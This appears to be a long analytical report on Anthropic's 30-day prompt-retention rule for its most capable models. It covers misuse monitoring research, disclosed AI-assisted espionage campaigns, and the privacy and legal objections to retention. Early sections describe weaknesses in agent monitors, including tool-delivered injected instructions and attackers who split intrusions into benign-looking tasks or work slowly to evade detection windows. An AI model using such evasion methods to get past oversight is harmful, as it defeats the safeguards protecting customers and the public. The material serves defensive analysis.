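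The monitors did worse on timing. The researchers measured how often a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. This happened 17% of the time for the monitor that read everything for signs of bad intent, and 33–50% of the time for monitors that judged the agent's actions. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, on preparatory steps, which matters for a system that blocks work in progress but much less for an investigator who reviews the account afterwards.

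The same benchmark included conversations in which a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool, such as an email it had opened. In these cases, the intent-reading monitor scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while a monitor that read the same text but judged the agent's actions scored 0.985. The prompts from a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, a lightweight sequential monitor for divided requests, also did badly here. A provider that wants to catch agents exceeding their instructions therefore has to record and examine what the agents do as well as what people type.

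A single model wrote nearly all the text of the artificial conversations behind these results, and Pramod and colleagues caution that the results don't measure robustness against a determined adversary. The results also support retention less than they appear to. A customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a real-time classifier can read the sequence without a stored copy. The gain across sessions and accounts does depend on storage, and Brown and colleagues (2026) measured it at about 11 percentage points in the harder simulation.

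### Summaries in place of text

If the pattern matters more than the words, a provider could keep a short summary of each session and delete the text. The summaries could resemble those made by *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents. Its prompt has a model describe each action in two lines of about ten words each, stating what the agent did and why. The model has to leave out code and search results and describe the action generically, so that the same action in two different programs produces nearly the same summary.

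Summarizing requests makes similar actions easy to group and removes much of the information a bank would want to protect, but it may also remove what an investigator needs. "Searched for a flaw in a file-sharing program" could equally describe the work of the program's maintainer or an intruder, and such a summary leaves out details like the name of the company whose server the intruder was targeting.

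Hierarchical summarisation condenses a long record by summarising each part and then summarising the summaries. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that this method improved the monitoring of agents that operate a computer, with a larger gain for the stronger of two monitoring models. Monitors' success rates on such tasks mostly fell between 65% and 85%, which is too low for a monitor to be the only safeguard, according to the paper. The monitors had the full record to summarise, so the gain shows that summaries help a model read long records, but not that a provider can safely delete the records.

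Anthropic has used summaries to look for misuse since at least 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model notes each conversation's topic, leaving out private details, and software groups similar notes. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. Analysts see only the groups. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the correct categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

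Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. No single conversation would have revealed the network. However, to protect users' privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, so it will miss an intruder working alone. It also treats details that identify a specific organisation as private, so it would remove the name of an intruder's target.

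These safeguards do not guarantee that summaries are harmless. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is a study of extracting private information from the output of systems like Clio. Clio also needs the original conversations as input, so it limits what analysts read, but the text must still be held for a time.

### Searching old records for a new attack

Summaries fail most clearly when an attack is novel. The attack gets past existing classifiers and looks like ordinary traffic at the time, so a model summarising it could easily leave out the odd phrase that made it work.

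Stored text lets a provider search past requests for an attack it has only just learned about. If a tester reports a new jailbreak on 20 October, engineers can turn the report into a search, using a characteristic phrase, a typical structure or an embedding of known examples, and run it over the stored text. Reviewers discard chance matches, then read what the remaining accounts did before and after the jailbreak succeeded, which may help them work out whom to warn. They also add the confirmed cases to the classifier's training examples. With a 30-day window, the search reaches back to 20 September. Without storage, the provider can block the technique from 20 October onwards but cannot find out who has already used it.

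In June, Amazon's researchers reported a technique for Fable 5 that could have led to a search of old records, the only way to tell whether anyone else had found it first.

Anthropic can keep flagged sessions for longer, but a novel attack usually produces no flag, so the most useful sessions are usually deleted on schedule. Searches of stored sessions also happen after an attack has begun. They can end an operation that is still running and help victims fix the vulnerability, but they can't undo a theft.

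*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares misuse monitoring at AI companies to "threat hunting", in which security staff search their systems for intruders instead of waiting for an alarm, and to the way banks analyze transactions for signs of fraud and money laundering.

Anthropic's September report contains one clear case of a search prompted by outside information. All Eyes on Wagner, a research group that investigates Russian influence in Africa, reported on a radio station in the Central African Republic. This led Anthropic to review its own data, and it found and removed an account that had been producing pro-Russian material for the station. It then built automated detection based on the account's behaviour. The case involved propaganda rather than an intrusion, but it followed the same sequence, in which an outside clue leads to a search of existing records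 for activity that automated checks had not stopped.

### Two campaigns and how Anthropic found them

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software split each intrusion into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several requests a second.

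Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Its report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" without further explanation. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions.

Stored prompts may not have been decisive in raising the first alarm, because several requests a second, sustained over time, would stand out even in a traffic log that contained no text. They were surely important over the next ten days, when investigators had to see what the operators had told Claude to attack in order to know which organisations to warn. The company used Claude to analyse what it called enormous amounts of data from the investigation. By its account, the group had still gone unnoticed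 for long enough to launch its campaign, so having the records was not enough to catch it at the start. The company said it was working on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

The September 2026 threat report describes a larger operation, GTG-10007, by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. The operators took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. They ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divides the work among others running in parallel. They also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so that each session could resume where an earlier one stopped.

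A classifier that reads a whole session might recognise an attack like this one, although news coverage has used the case to illustrate why single-request checks fall short. If an agent loads a saved file of targets and stolen passwords at the start of a session, that session contains much of the evidence. Linked records would also show that one team was reverse-engineering security products while another was probing governments that used them.

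Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. Its account of the case doesn't explain what first drew its attention, so it is unknown whether stored prompts were decisive for detection. But investigators needed detailed records to reconstruct the work, which included thousands of decompiling steps and a workflow that produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in one month.

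Neither campaign is evidence for the new rule specifically. GTG-1002 came nine months before the rule took effect, and in every cyber case in the September report the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, to which the rule doesn't apply. Anthropic therefore caught these groups with the records and methods it already had. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards with making the models much less useful for attacks. The rule would matter for a similar group working through a business account with zero data retention, but neither report identifies such a case.

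Published cases are also a selected sample, because a company can describe only the operations it has caught. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found using both automated safeguards and investigators. Readers can't tell from that total how many accounts Anthropic would have missed without stored text.

### Why 30 days

The case for storing some data is stronger than the case for storing it for 30 days. In its explanation to customers, Anthropic argues that detection requires keeping prompts temporarily, but it gives no reason for choosing 30 days. That period matches the ordinary retention setting for Anthropic's API workspaces and the default for OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, so Anthropic probably adopted a familiar figure instead of deriving one from how attackers behave.

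Known attacks don't suggest a single retention period. Some of the breaches in the September report took two or three hours, and for those the speed of the analysis matters far more than the age of the oldest record. A system that reads a month of prompts once a week will detect them late, however much it keeps. Three weeks of activity on a stolen key fits within a month of records. The hacktivist's month on stolen keys barely fits, and a provider that wanted to compare it with the owner's earlier habits would need records from before it began.

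In the invented example, 30 days is not a special threshold either. If an account sends one suspicious request every two days, the estimated probability that it belongs to an attacker is about 1% with a 20-day window, 25% with 30 days and 91% with 40. At one request every three days, the 40-day figure drops to about 8%. An attacker can evade any fixed window by working slowly enough, but at that pace 20 requests take two months. Speed is much of what attackers gain from using AI, so a window that slows them down is useful even if it never catches them.

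Because flagged material is exempt from deletion, the retention window only determines how long an attack can go unrecognised before its records start to be deleted. Anthropic could work out a suitable length by checking how old the earliest useful evidence was for each account it has already banned. A 30-day window would be hard to justify if almost all of that evidence was less than ten days old, and too short if much of it was more than a month old.

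A provider could also keep some records longer than others. It might delete text after a week or two and keep a score for each account for a year, which would let slow evidence add up with less harm to confidentiality. But once the text was deleted, nobody could reinterpret the score, and an innocent customer would have no way to show that the original requests were harmless.

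## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as covered models. Anthropic or the cloud company that resells the model keeps every prompt and output for 30 days, so that automated systems can look for attacks spread over many requests. Most customers saw no change, because Anthropic was already keeping their text.

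### Models and customers

By November, Anthropic's list of covered models had grown to six, comprising versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic describes a covered model as substantially more capable than earlier ones, for example in software engineering, scientific reasoning or cyber security, in a way that creates elevated risk if someone misuses it. The company gives no threshold score, so customers can't predict whether the rule will cover a future release. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026), Anthropic said it would not impose a similar requirement on its latest Opus model. A firm that refuses retention can therefore keep using Opus under zero data retention (ZDR).

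The rule changed the terms only for businesses that had ZDR. Some used Anthropic's API directly, some had ZDR for the programming tool Claude Code under a Claude Enterprise contract, and others bought access through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Nothing changed for consumers on the Free, Pro and Max plans, or for employees who used the chat app or Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, through Claude Enterprise, because Anthropic already retained their conversations. Before the rule, Anthropic could therefore have held a month of a bank's staff chats while storing none of the requests from the bank's own software.

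Anthropic refused to serve the new models to customers with zero-retention agreements until they agreed to retention, so a customer who did nothing kept its old terms and its old models. Forrester summarised the rule as overriding those earlier agreements, but in practice Anthropic did not begin storing text that it had promised to discard.

### Switching retention on

Customers who use the API directly control retention separately for each workspace. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes the procedure. When the API rejects a request from a ZDR workspace, it returns an error stating that the model requires retention. Only an administrator or owner of the organisation can turn on retention, by selecting the 30-day option and accepting a notice that adds Section F of Anthropic's Service Specific Terms to the organisation's contract. Existing keys then work for covered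 models, usually immediately but in rare cases after up to an hour.

The change isn't retroactive, so Anthropic doesn't get copies of anything the customer sent earlier. But it applies to the whole workspace. If a law firm turns on retention in a workspace where it also uses Opus to read client files, it appears to give up ZDR for the Opus requests too. It can avoid this by creating a separate workspace for Fable and leaving the others as they are.

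An administrator can normally turn retention off again on the same page. However, Anthropic does not let a workspace return to ZDR if it uses customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls and can use to decide who decrypts the stored text.

Microsoft Foundry applies the setting to an entire Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to bill cloud customers, so a company with ZDR on its subscription has to open another one for covered models. On Google Cloud, the customer enables retention in its cloud environment and the text stays with Google. Claude Code follows the setting of whichever service it connects to.

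Amazon sells Claude through two services. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) and handles the retained text as it does for direct customers. Amazon runs the other service, Bedrock.

### The change on Amazon Bedrock

When AWS announced Fable 5 on Bedrock in June, customers could use the model only by selecting a setting called `provider_data_share`, which allowed Amazon to keep their prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic. AWS warned that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that the developers of all earlier models on Bedrock never saw customers' text, and that Bedrock had passed many companies' legal and procurement reviews because of this guarantee.

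Amazon has since ended the sharing. By July, Anthropic's help page said that retained data from Bedrock stays in AWS. On 1 September, Amazon announced Fable 5.1 with a new required setting, `aws_review`, under which Amazon's own staff do any human review (the announcement is reposted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*). AWS's *Data retention* now lists `provider_data_share` as a legacy setting that doesn't affect where the data goes.

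The June warning and the later assurance are compatible because they describe different arrangements. It is unclear whether any text reached Anthropic in between. AWS states that it does not share content with model developers "today", but this does not establish whether Anthropic received confidential files from a customer who opted in on the first day and sent them that week.

The current settings range from `none` (ZDR) through `default` and `aws_review` to the legacy `provider_data_share`. Bedrock blocks a request if the customer's setting is below the model's minimum, which is `aws_review` for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Choosing `aws_review` doesn't expose the customer's other work, because Opus 4.8 permits `none` and AWS doesn't retain its text under any account setting. Bedrock's design is more protective here than Anthropic's workspace switch.

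A company can also write a rule that stops employees from choosing a setting above a given level. One of AWS's example rules allows retention but forbids human review, which makes Fable unavailable throughout the company. Customers choose the setting separately for each AWS region, but if they let Amazon spread requests across regions, the retained text stays in whichever region processed the request. A firm that must keep records in one country would have to switch that feature off.

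### From storage to deletion

Suppose a developer at a bank, using a workspace with retention turned on, asks Fable 5.1 to trace a fault in the bank's login system. Anthropic stores the prompt and output, and its automated safety systems assess them. If the systems find nothing suspicious, Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days.

If the systems flag the text, an approved reviewer can open it. The tamper-proof access log makes it hard for an employee to read the bank's code secretly, but it doesn't limit the grounds on which Anthropic may authorise a review. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and audit logs of access.

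Different rules apply to reviewers on Bedrock. AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and reserves the right to review any request, because Anthropic requires human review for access to the model. A Bedrock customer therefore relies on Amazon's internal controls instead of Anthropic's.

A flag also stops the 30-day deletion. Anthropic describes such cases as rare but gives no figure, and its policy page sets no limit on how long it may keep the text. The only limit it has published for flagged sessions is two years, in its general API guide. If that limit applies here, the developer's question about the login system could remain in Anthropic's records until 2028. Anthropic also keeps text for as long as the law requires it to.

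Even if only one in 1,000 sessions is flagged, a firm that runs 50,000 sessions a month would add 50 a month to the longer-lived store. If Anthropic kept each for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 1,200 of them. Most of these flags could be false, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

A comment in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes Anthropic's June promise to use retained text only for safety. That promise seems to leave room for training misuse classifiers on the text. A consumer privacy policy covering the Free, Pro and Max plans expressly allowed Anthropic to use flagged conversations to improve its detection, including through training. For the successor system, in which customers hold the records, Pogorelec reports a stricter promise that rules out training classifiers as well as models. The explicit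 exclusion there suggests that the June promise did not include one.

### Three versions of the policy page

Anthropic has rewritten its description of these terms at least twice. The same Hacker News link led to the June version, and lebovic's post preserves much of the text. The main differences are as follows.

| | June | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | Only after a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled procedure, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm" | Same as July |
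| Limits on reviewers' tools | No exporting, copying or downloading | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| What Anthropic may keep beyond 30 days | Text that is part of a safety investigation or that the law requires it to keep | Text that automated systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep | Same as July |
| Technical white paper | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Use of Fable under ZDR | No | No | Yes, for organisations that Anthropic has notified |

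The July revision gave Anthropic more discretion on each of the first three points. In June, Anthropic named two situations in which staff could read a conversation. In July, it dropped the word "serious" and named only one situation, as an example, so customers can't rule out other grounds for review.

The change in what Anthropic may keep matters more in practice. Presumably a person has to decide to open a safety investigation, whereas a classifier can flag a conversation on its own. A false flag that nobody pursued could therefore prevent deletion under the July wording, which it would not have done under the June wording. Anthropic's list of covered models still used the "safety investigation" wording in late November, so the company was publishing two different exceptions for the same data.

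Anthropic may not have loosened its practice. It may have corrected a June text that described its systems inaccurately, and reviewers may still be unable to copy what they read. But by July the help page no longer promised that they couldn't, and customers can hold the company only to what it has promised. A bank that cares about the difference would need the stricter wording in its contract.

The white paper was supposed to explain the threat model for the retained data, meaning which attacks Anthropic had considered and how it defended against them. Customers have reason to ask about this, since a month of prompts from many companies would be valuable to a thief. In June and July, Anthropic directed readers to the paper in its Trust Center, where it publishes security documents. By October it had removed those references from the policy page, although it still sent API customers to the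 Trust Center for other documentation.

### An unpopular rule and a temporary exemption

In a passage of its second Risk Report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic published the 186-page report, which covers February to July, on 14 August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The prediction makes it harder to explain the rule as a way to gain commercially useful data, but it isn't evidence that retention catches more attackers.

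OpenAI did not follow suit, and five days after the report appeared it previewed a monitoring system that would preserve ZDR. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until that system was ready. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2.

The 30-day requirement remained the default in late November, and Anthropic had exempted only the customers it chose, although Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* described the announcement as a replacement of the rule. The exemption covers a customer's internal business applications. A company that sells a product built on Claude needs separate terms with Anthropic to offer the same arrangement to its clients. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others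 can apply. On Bedrock, Anthropic decides who qualifies, and Amazon then makes the `none` setting available to that account for the relevant model. The exemption doesn't cover Mythos models.

The exemption affects only storage and human review of stored text. Real-time classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption at any time, including in response to misuse.

Anthropic waived retention for some of its largest customers eighteen days after calling it essential in its August report. The waiver makes sense if the main danger is a customer who intends harm, since an established bank is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack. It makes less sense if the danger is stolen credentials, which Anthropic itself gave as a reason for monitoring, because a thief using the bank's key would also be exempt. Anthropic evidently judged this risk acceptable for a limited time.

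The exemption is supposed to end as customers move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, whose public beta opened on 23 November. The beta did not yet support Microsoft Foundry, so Foundry customers without the exemption still had to either accept the default 30-day retention to use Fable or stay with models the rule did not cover.

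## Privacy and legal objections to retention

When a provider stores a company's prompts for a month, a thief could steal them, a court could order the provider to preserve them or hand them over, the provider's staff could read them, and its managers could later find a new use for them. Anthropic has answered each of these objections, some better than others. European data-protection law limits what a provider may keep, but the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to track serious incidents, which gives them a reason to keep records.

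### What a thief would find

A coding agent such as Claude Code chooses which files to read for a task and sends their contents to the model. A commenter in lebovic's thread objected that for such a tool "all traffic" amounts to the entire codebase. A single session reveals less than that, but a team of 50 developers could easily send most of the code they maintain within a month, along with any passwords left in the files. Willing (2026) adds in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that an agent that browses the web and works through Slack requests for days can encounter far more company data than a chatbot reading a customer-service transcript.

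Retention poses the greatest risk to security teams. An approved partner that uses Mythos 5 to search its own software sends the code and receives a list of flaws, perhaps with working exploits. Until the firm fixes those flaws, a copy of the conversation would show an intruder how to break in. A store of such conversations from many firms would be more useful to an intruder than any single firm's code, so monitoring meant to prevent attacks could help an attacker.

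Anthropic replies that it runs a documented security programme, tests it regularly and will notify customers of a breach as their contracts provide. A firm that is notified can change its passwords, but it can't make its source code secret again. Encryption keys held by the customer prevent a thief who copies the disks from reading them, but they do less against one who takes over the software that decrypts the text for scanning. Deletion after 30 days protects better, since a thief who got in today would find only the past month's conversations and those that Anthropic had kept longer. So far, neither Anthropic's policy pages nor the press accounts of the dispute report a theft of retained prompts.

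### The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other news publishers, which are suing the company for copyright infringement, wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, so possible evidence was disappearing during the case.

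Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. In January 2025, she asked whether it could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. By May, the company had still not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until the court decided otherwise. The order expressly included logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

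OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she declined within days because she thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

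According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to API customers without ZDR. The court clarified on 27 May that it had not meant to include ChatGPT Enterprise customers, although OpenAI did store their chats. Wang's order contains no exemption for API customers with ZDR, who were unaffected only because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve.

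The duty to save new logs lasted until 26 September, 136 days after the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it on terms that both sides had agreed to. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

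OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025. The data presumably starts in April, before the order, because on 13 May OpenAI still had about 30 days of logs awaiting deletion. A preservation order covers the logs already held as well as everything that follows, in this case about 166 days of text from a service that promised to delete it after 30. A 30-day limit therefore holds only if no court intervenes. Anthropic's rule also exempts text that the law requires it to keep.

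OpenAI fought the order and stored the saved logs in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. In October 2025 it said it would not turn them over to the Times or the court "at this time". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with AI like those with a lawyer or doctor.

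The publishers later obtained an order for 20 million de-identified conversations, which OpenAI also resisted. A Times spokesperson said that no user's privacy was at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. De-identification reduces the risk, but it works poorly when users describe their own lives or their employer's plans in the text. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, blamed OpenAI for holding so much data. His criticism applies to any large store of data. The people who wrote the preserved chats were not parties to the lawsuit, and a business whose prompts a provider retains could end up in the same position.

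### Staff access and new uses

To address fears about insiders, Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of staff access, which discourages snooping and helps to prove it afterwards. But for some documents, any reading by Anthropic's staff is harmful, even if the reviewer is honest and follows every procedure. Many regulated customers told Anthropic that their own people must review any flagged conversations, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

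One objection is that text collected to catch attackers could also be used to train models, study customers' business or answer government requests. Anthropic has clearly promised not to train new models on the text, but its promise to use the text only for safety is looser because Anthropic decides what counts as safety.

Forrester raised "potential government visibility" as a concern because the 30-day retention window matches the one in a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release. That framework is voluntary and covers models, not customers' prompts. Thirty days was also a common retention period in the industry before the rule, so the match is weak evidence of a connection. A government could still demand stored records through the courts, as it can from any company that has them.

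### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It applies to a prompt containing a customer's complaint or an employee's appraisal, but not to most source code. Willing's article asserts that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, but cites no provision. The regulation allows storage under certain conditions, including three in Article 5 that are relevant here.

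- **Purpose limitation:** an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and not reuse it in an incompatible way.
- **Data minimisation:** it may process only the data that the purpose requires.
- **Storage limitation:** it may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.

National Law Review's *Under the GDPR, do companies that transmit personal information to an AI* applies these conditions to prompts. It advises a company that controls the settings to have the AI service store input only as long as the processing requires. That time is close to zero if the purpose is to answer the prompt, but if detecting attacks is a legitimate purpose of its own, the limit is however long detection takes. The dispute is then over evidence of how long that is. Article 5 also requires the responsible organisation to show that it complies, and Anthropic has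 published no analysis of why it needs 30 days rather than ten.

Responsibility depends on whether an organisation is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A business customer is normally the controller and its AI provider the processor. Anthropic says it is the data processor for the services it runs, and that the cloud company is the processor for Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service. But under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of some processing counts as a controller for that processing.

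The case for treating Anthropic as a controller of the retained copy is strong, because Anthropic chose the purpose, the 30-day period and the conditions for human review. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, counts the duration of storage and the choice of who gets access among the "essential means" that a controller must decide. Customers also do not usually instruct their vendors to investigate them. Anthropic can answer that an administrator gives this instruction by accepting the retention terms, and that some of the monitoring, such as the search for stolen keys, protects the customer. But a customer who declines the terms can't use the model, which weakens the first answer. No European court or regulator appears to have decided the question for these services.

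If Anthropic is a controller, it needs its own legal basis, most likely legitimate interests under Article 6 of the GDPR. The interest must be genuine, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Recital 49, in the GDPR's non-binding preamble, recognises network and information security as such an interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Detecting a thief who uses a customer's stolen key fits the recital well, but detecting a customer who attacks someone else's network fits less well, and looking for work on biological weapons hardly fits at all. Anthropic could still defend the last two as legitimate interests without the recital.

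Necessity is the harder test, since processing is difficult to call necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Anthropic now offers a system that leaves the records with the customer. Unless Anthropic can show that keeping its own copy helps it detect more attacks, it will struggle to justify doing so for customers who can use that system.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, published a review of about 180 AI products in September 2026. It examined legitimate interests mainly as a basis for training, but two of its positions are relevant to misuse monitoring. Some companies had kept quiet about their fraud detection systems, fearing that criminals would evade them. According to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the regulator holds that later disclosure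 does not replace a company's duty to inform people beforehand. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) adds that the regulator expects detailed written assessments and may ask a company to pause a launch if it gets only general assurances. Anthropic has announced its monitoring, but someone whose name appears in a bank's prompt is unlikely to have read the announcement.

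The text may still fall under the GDPR after names are removed. Under draft EDPB guidelines of July 2026, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on who can identify the people in it. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that a processor would take on the controller's position. If a bank can still tell whom a summary describes, the summary remains personal data in its processor's hands, even if the processor cannot tell. As a processor, Anthropic therefore could not treat stripped-down records as anonymous while the customer could identify people in them, and as a controller it would have to justify collecting the originals.

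### Health records, legal privilege and bank secrecy

Under US health-privacy law (HIPAA), a hospital must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a vendor that handles patient data for it. HIPAA does not require the vendor to delete that data immediately, so storing it for 30 days is compatible with the law. The obstacle is how the vendor's service is configured. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes arrangements in which a hospital cannot have both the agreement and the newest models.

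| Set-up, for a customer that has signed a BAA | Does the BAA apply? | Are covered models available? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API with ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Regular API with 30-day retention | No | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with retention and the HIPAA settings | Yes | Yes |

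A hospital that had relied on zero data retention (ZDR) and switched retention on for the regular API would get access to Fable but lose the agreement covering its patient data. It would have to move to a separate HIPAA-ready API organisation, because one organisation can't have both arrangements. Under either arrangement, a mistaken flag could also leave a patient's details in Anthropic's records long after the 30-day retention period.

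The legal position is less certain for lawyers. Attorney–client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer, but sharing them with an outsider can forfeit the privilege. Law firms already use email hosts and document services without forfeiting it, because those vendors act for the firm and keep its material confidential. An AI provider that stores a prompt to check the firm for misuse acts partly for itself, so an opponent in court could argue that sending the prompt forfeited the privilege. A lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality is wider than privilege and may require the client's consent before the firm sends the prompt.

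Bank secrecy rules differ by country, and in Switzerland revealing a client's information can be a crime. American banks must protect customer data and supervise the vendors that handle it. They must also keep their reports of suspicious transactions confidential, but an employee who asked a model to polish one would put its contents in the provider's stored prompts. Anyone who read a draft merger document in those prompts would have inside information.

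For many firms, retention creates practical difficulties before any legal dispute reaches court. Anthropic learned from its customers that adding another "trusted data vendor" means notifying all of their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and auditing. Better security at Anthropic would not remove that work.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

European law also gives providers a reason to monitor what users do. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

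The voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed in 2025, commits signatories to monitor their models after release, report the most serious incidents within days of learning of them, and keep the documentation for at least five years. If an attacker used a model to shut down a power grid, a developer with no record of the requests would have little to report beyond what the victim already knew.

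These duties support some record-keeping, but they don't require providers to store every customer's prompts. A developer can learn of incidents from victims, customers and flagged sessions, and under the code, privacy-preserving logging is one way to monitor use. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force. A provider could cite Article 55 to show that its interest in monitoring is legitimate, but it would still have to prove that keeping the full text for 30 days is necessary. It could hardly claim that it was legally obliged to keep the text, since the Act doesn't order this.

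### What customers did and what they complained about

The clearest reported refusal came from Microsoft, a day after Fable 5's release. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* relays an account from The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft had restricted the model internally while its lawyers studied the retention terms, out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The restriction was narrow. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that it applied to the menu of models in employees' internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and that other Claude models stayed available because they ran under ZDR. Microsoft also sells Fable 5 to its own cloud customers.

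There is less evidence of a wider backlash. Metz mentions pushback on social media, and the Hacker News thread had 157 points and 18 comments after a day, a modest response for that site. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* mentions only concerns from "some enterprise customers". Willing writes that banks, healthcare providers and law firms cannot adopt the models, but does not name one that declined. Anthropic says that many customers "found it difficult".

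There is much better evidence that firms negotiated for different terms. Anthropic worked on an alternative with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, helped define who should hold the data and the keys and when a person could look at the data. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative, according to PYMNTS. Stripe, a payments company, expects the new system to let it use covered models while keeping the logs in its own Amazon account.

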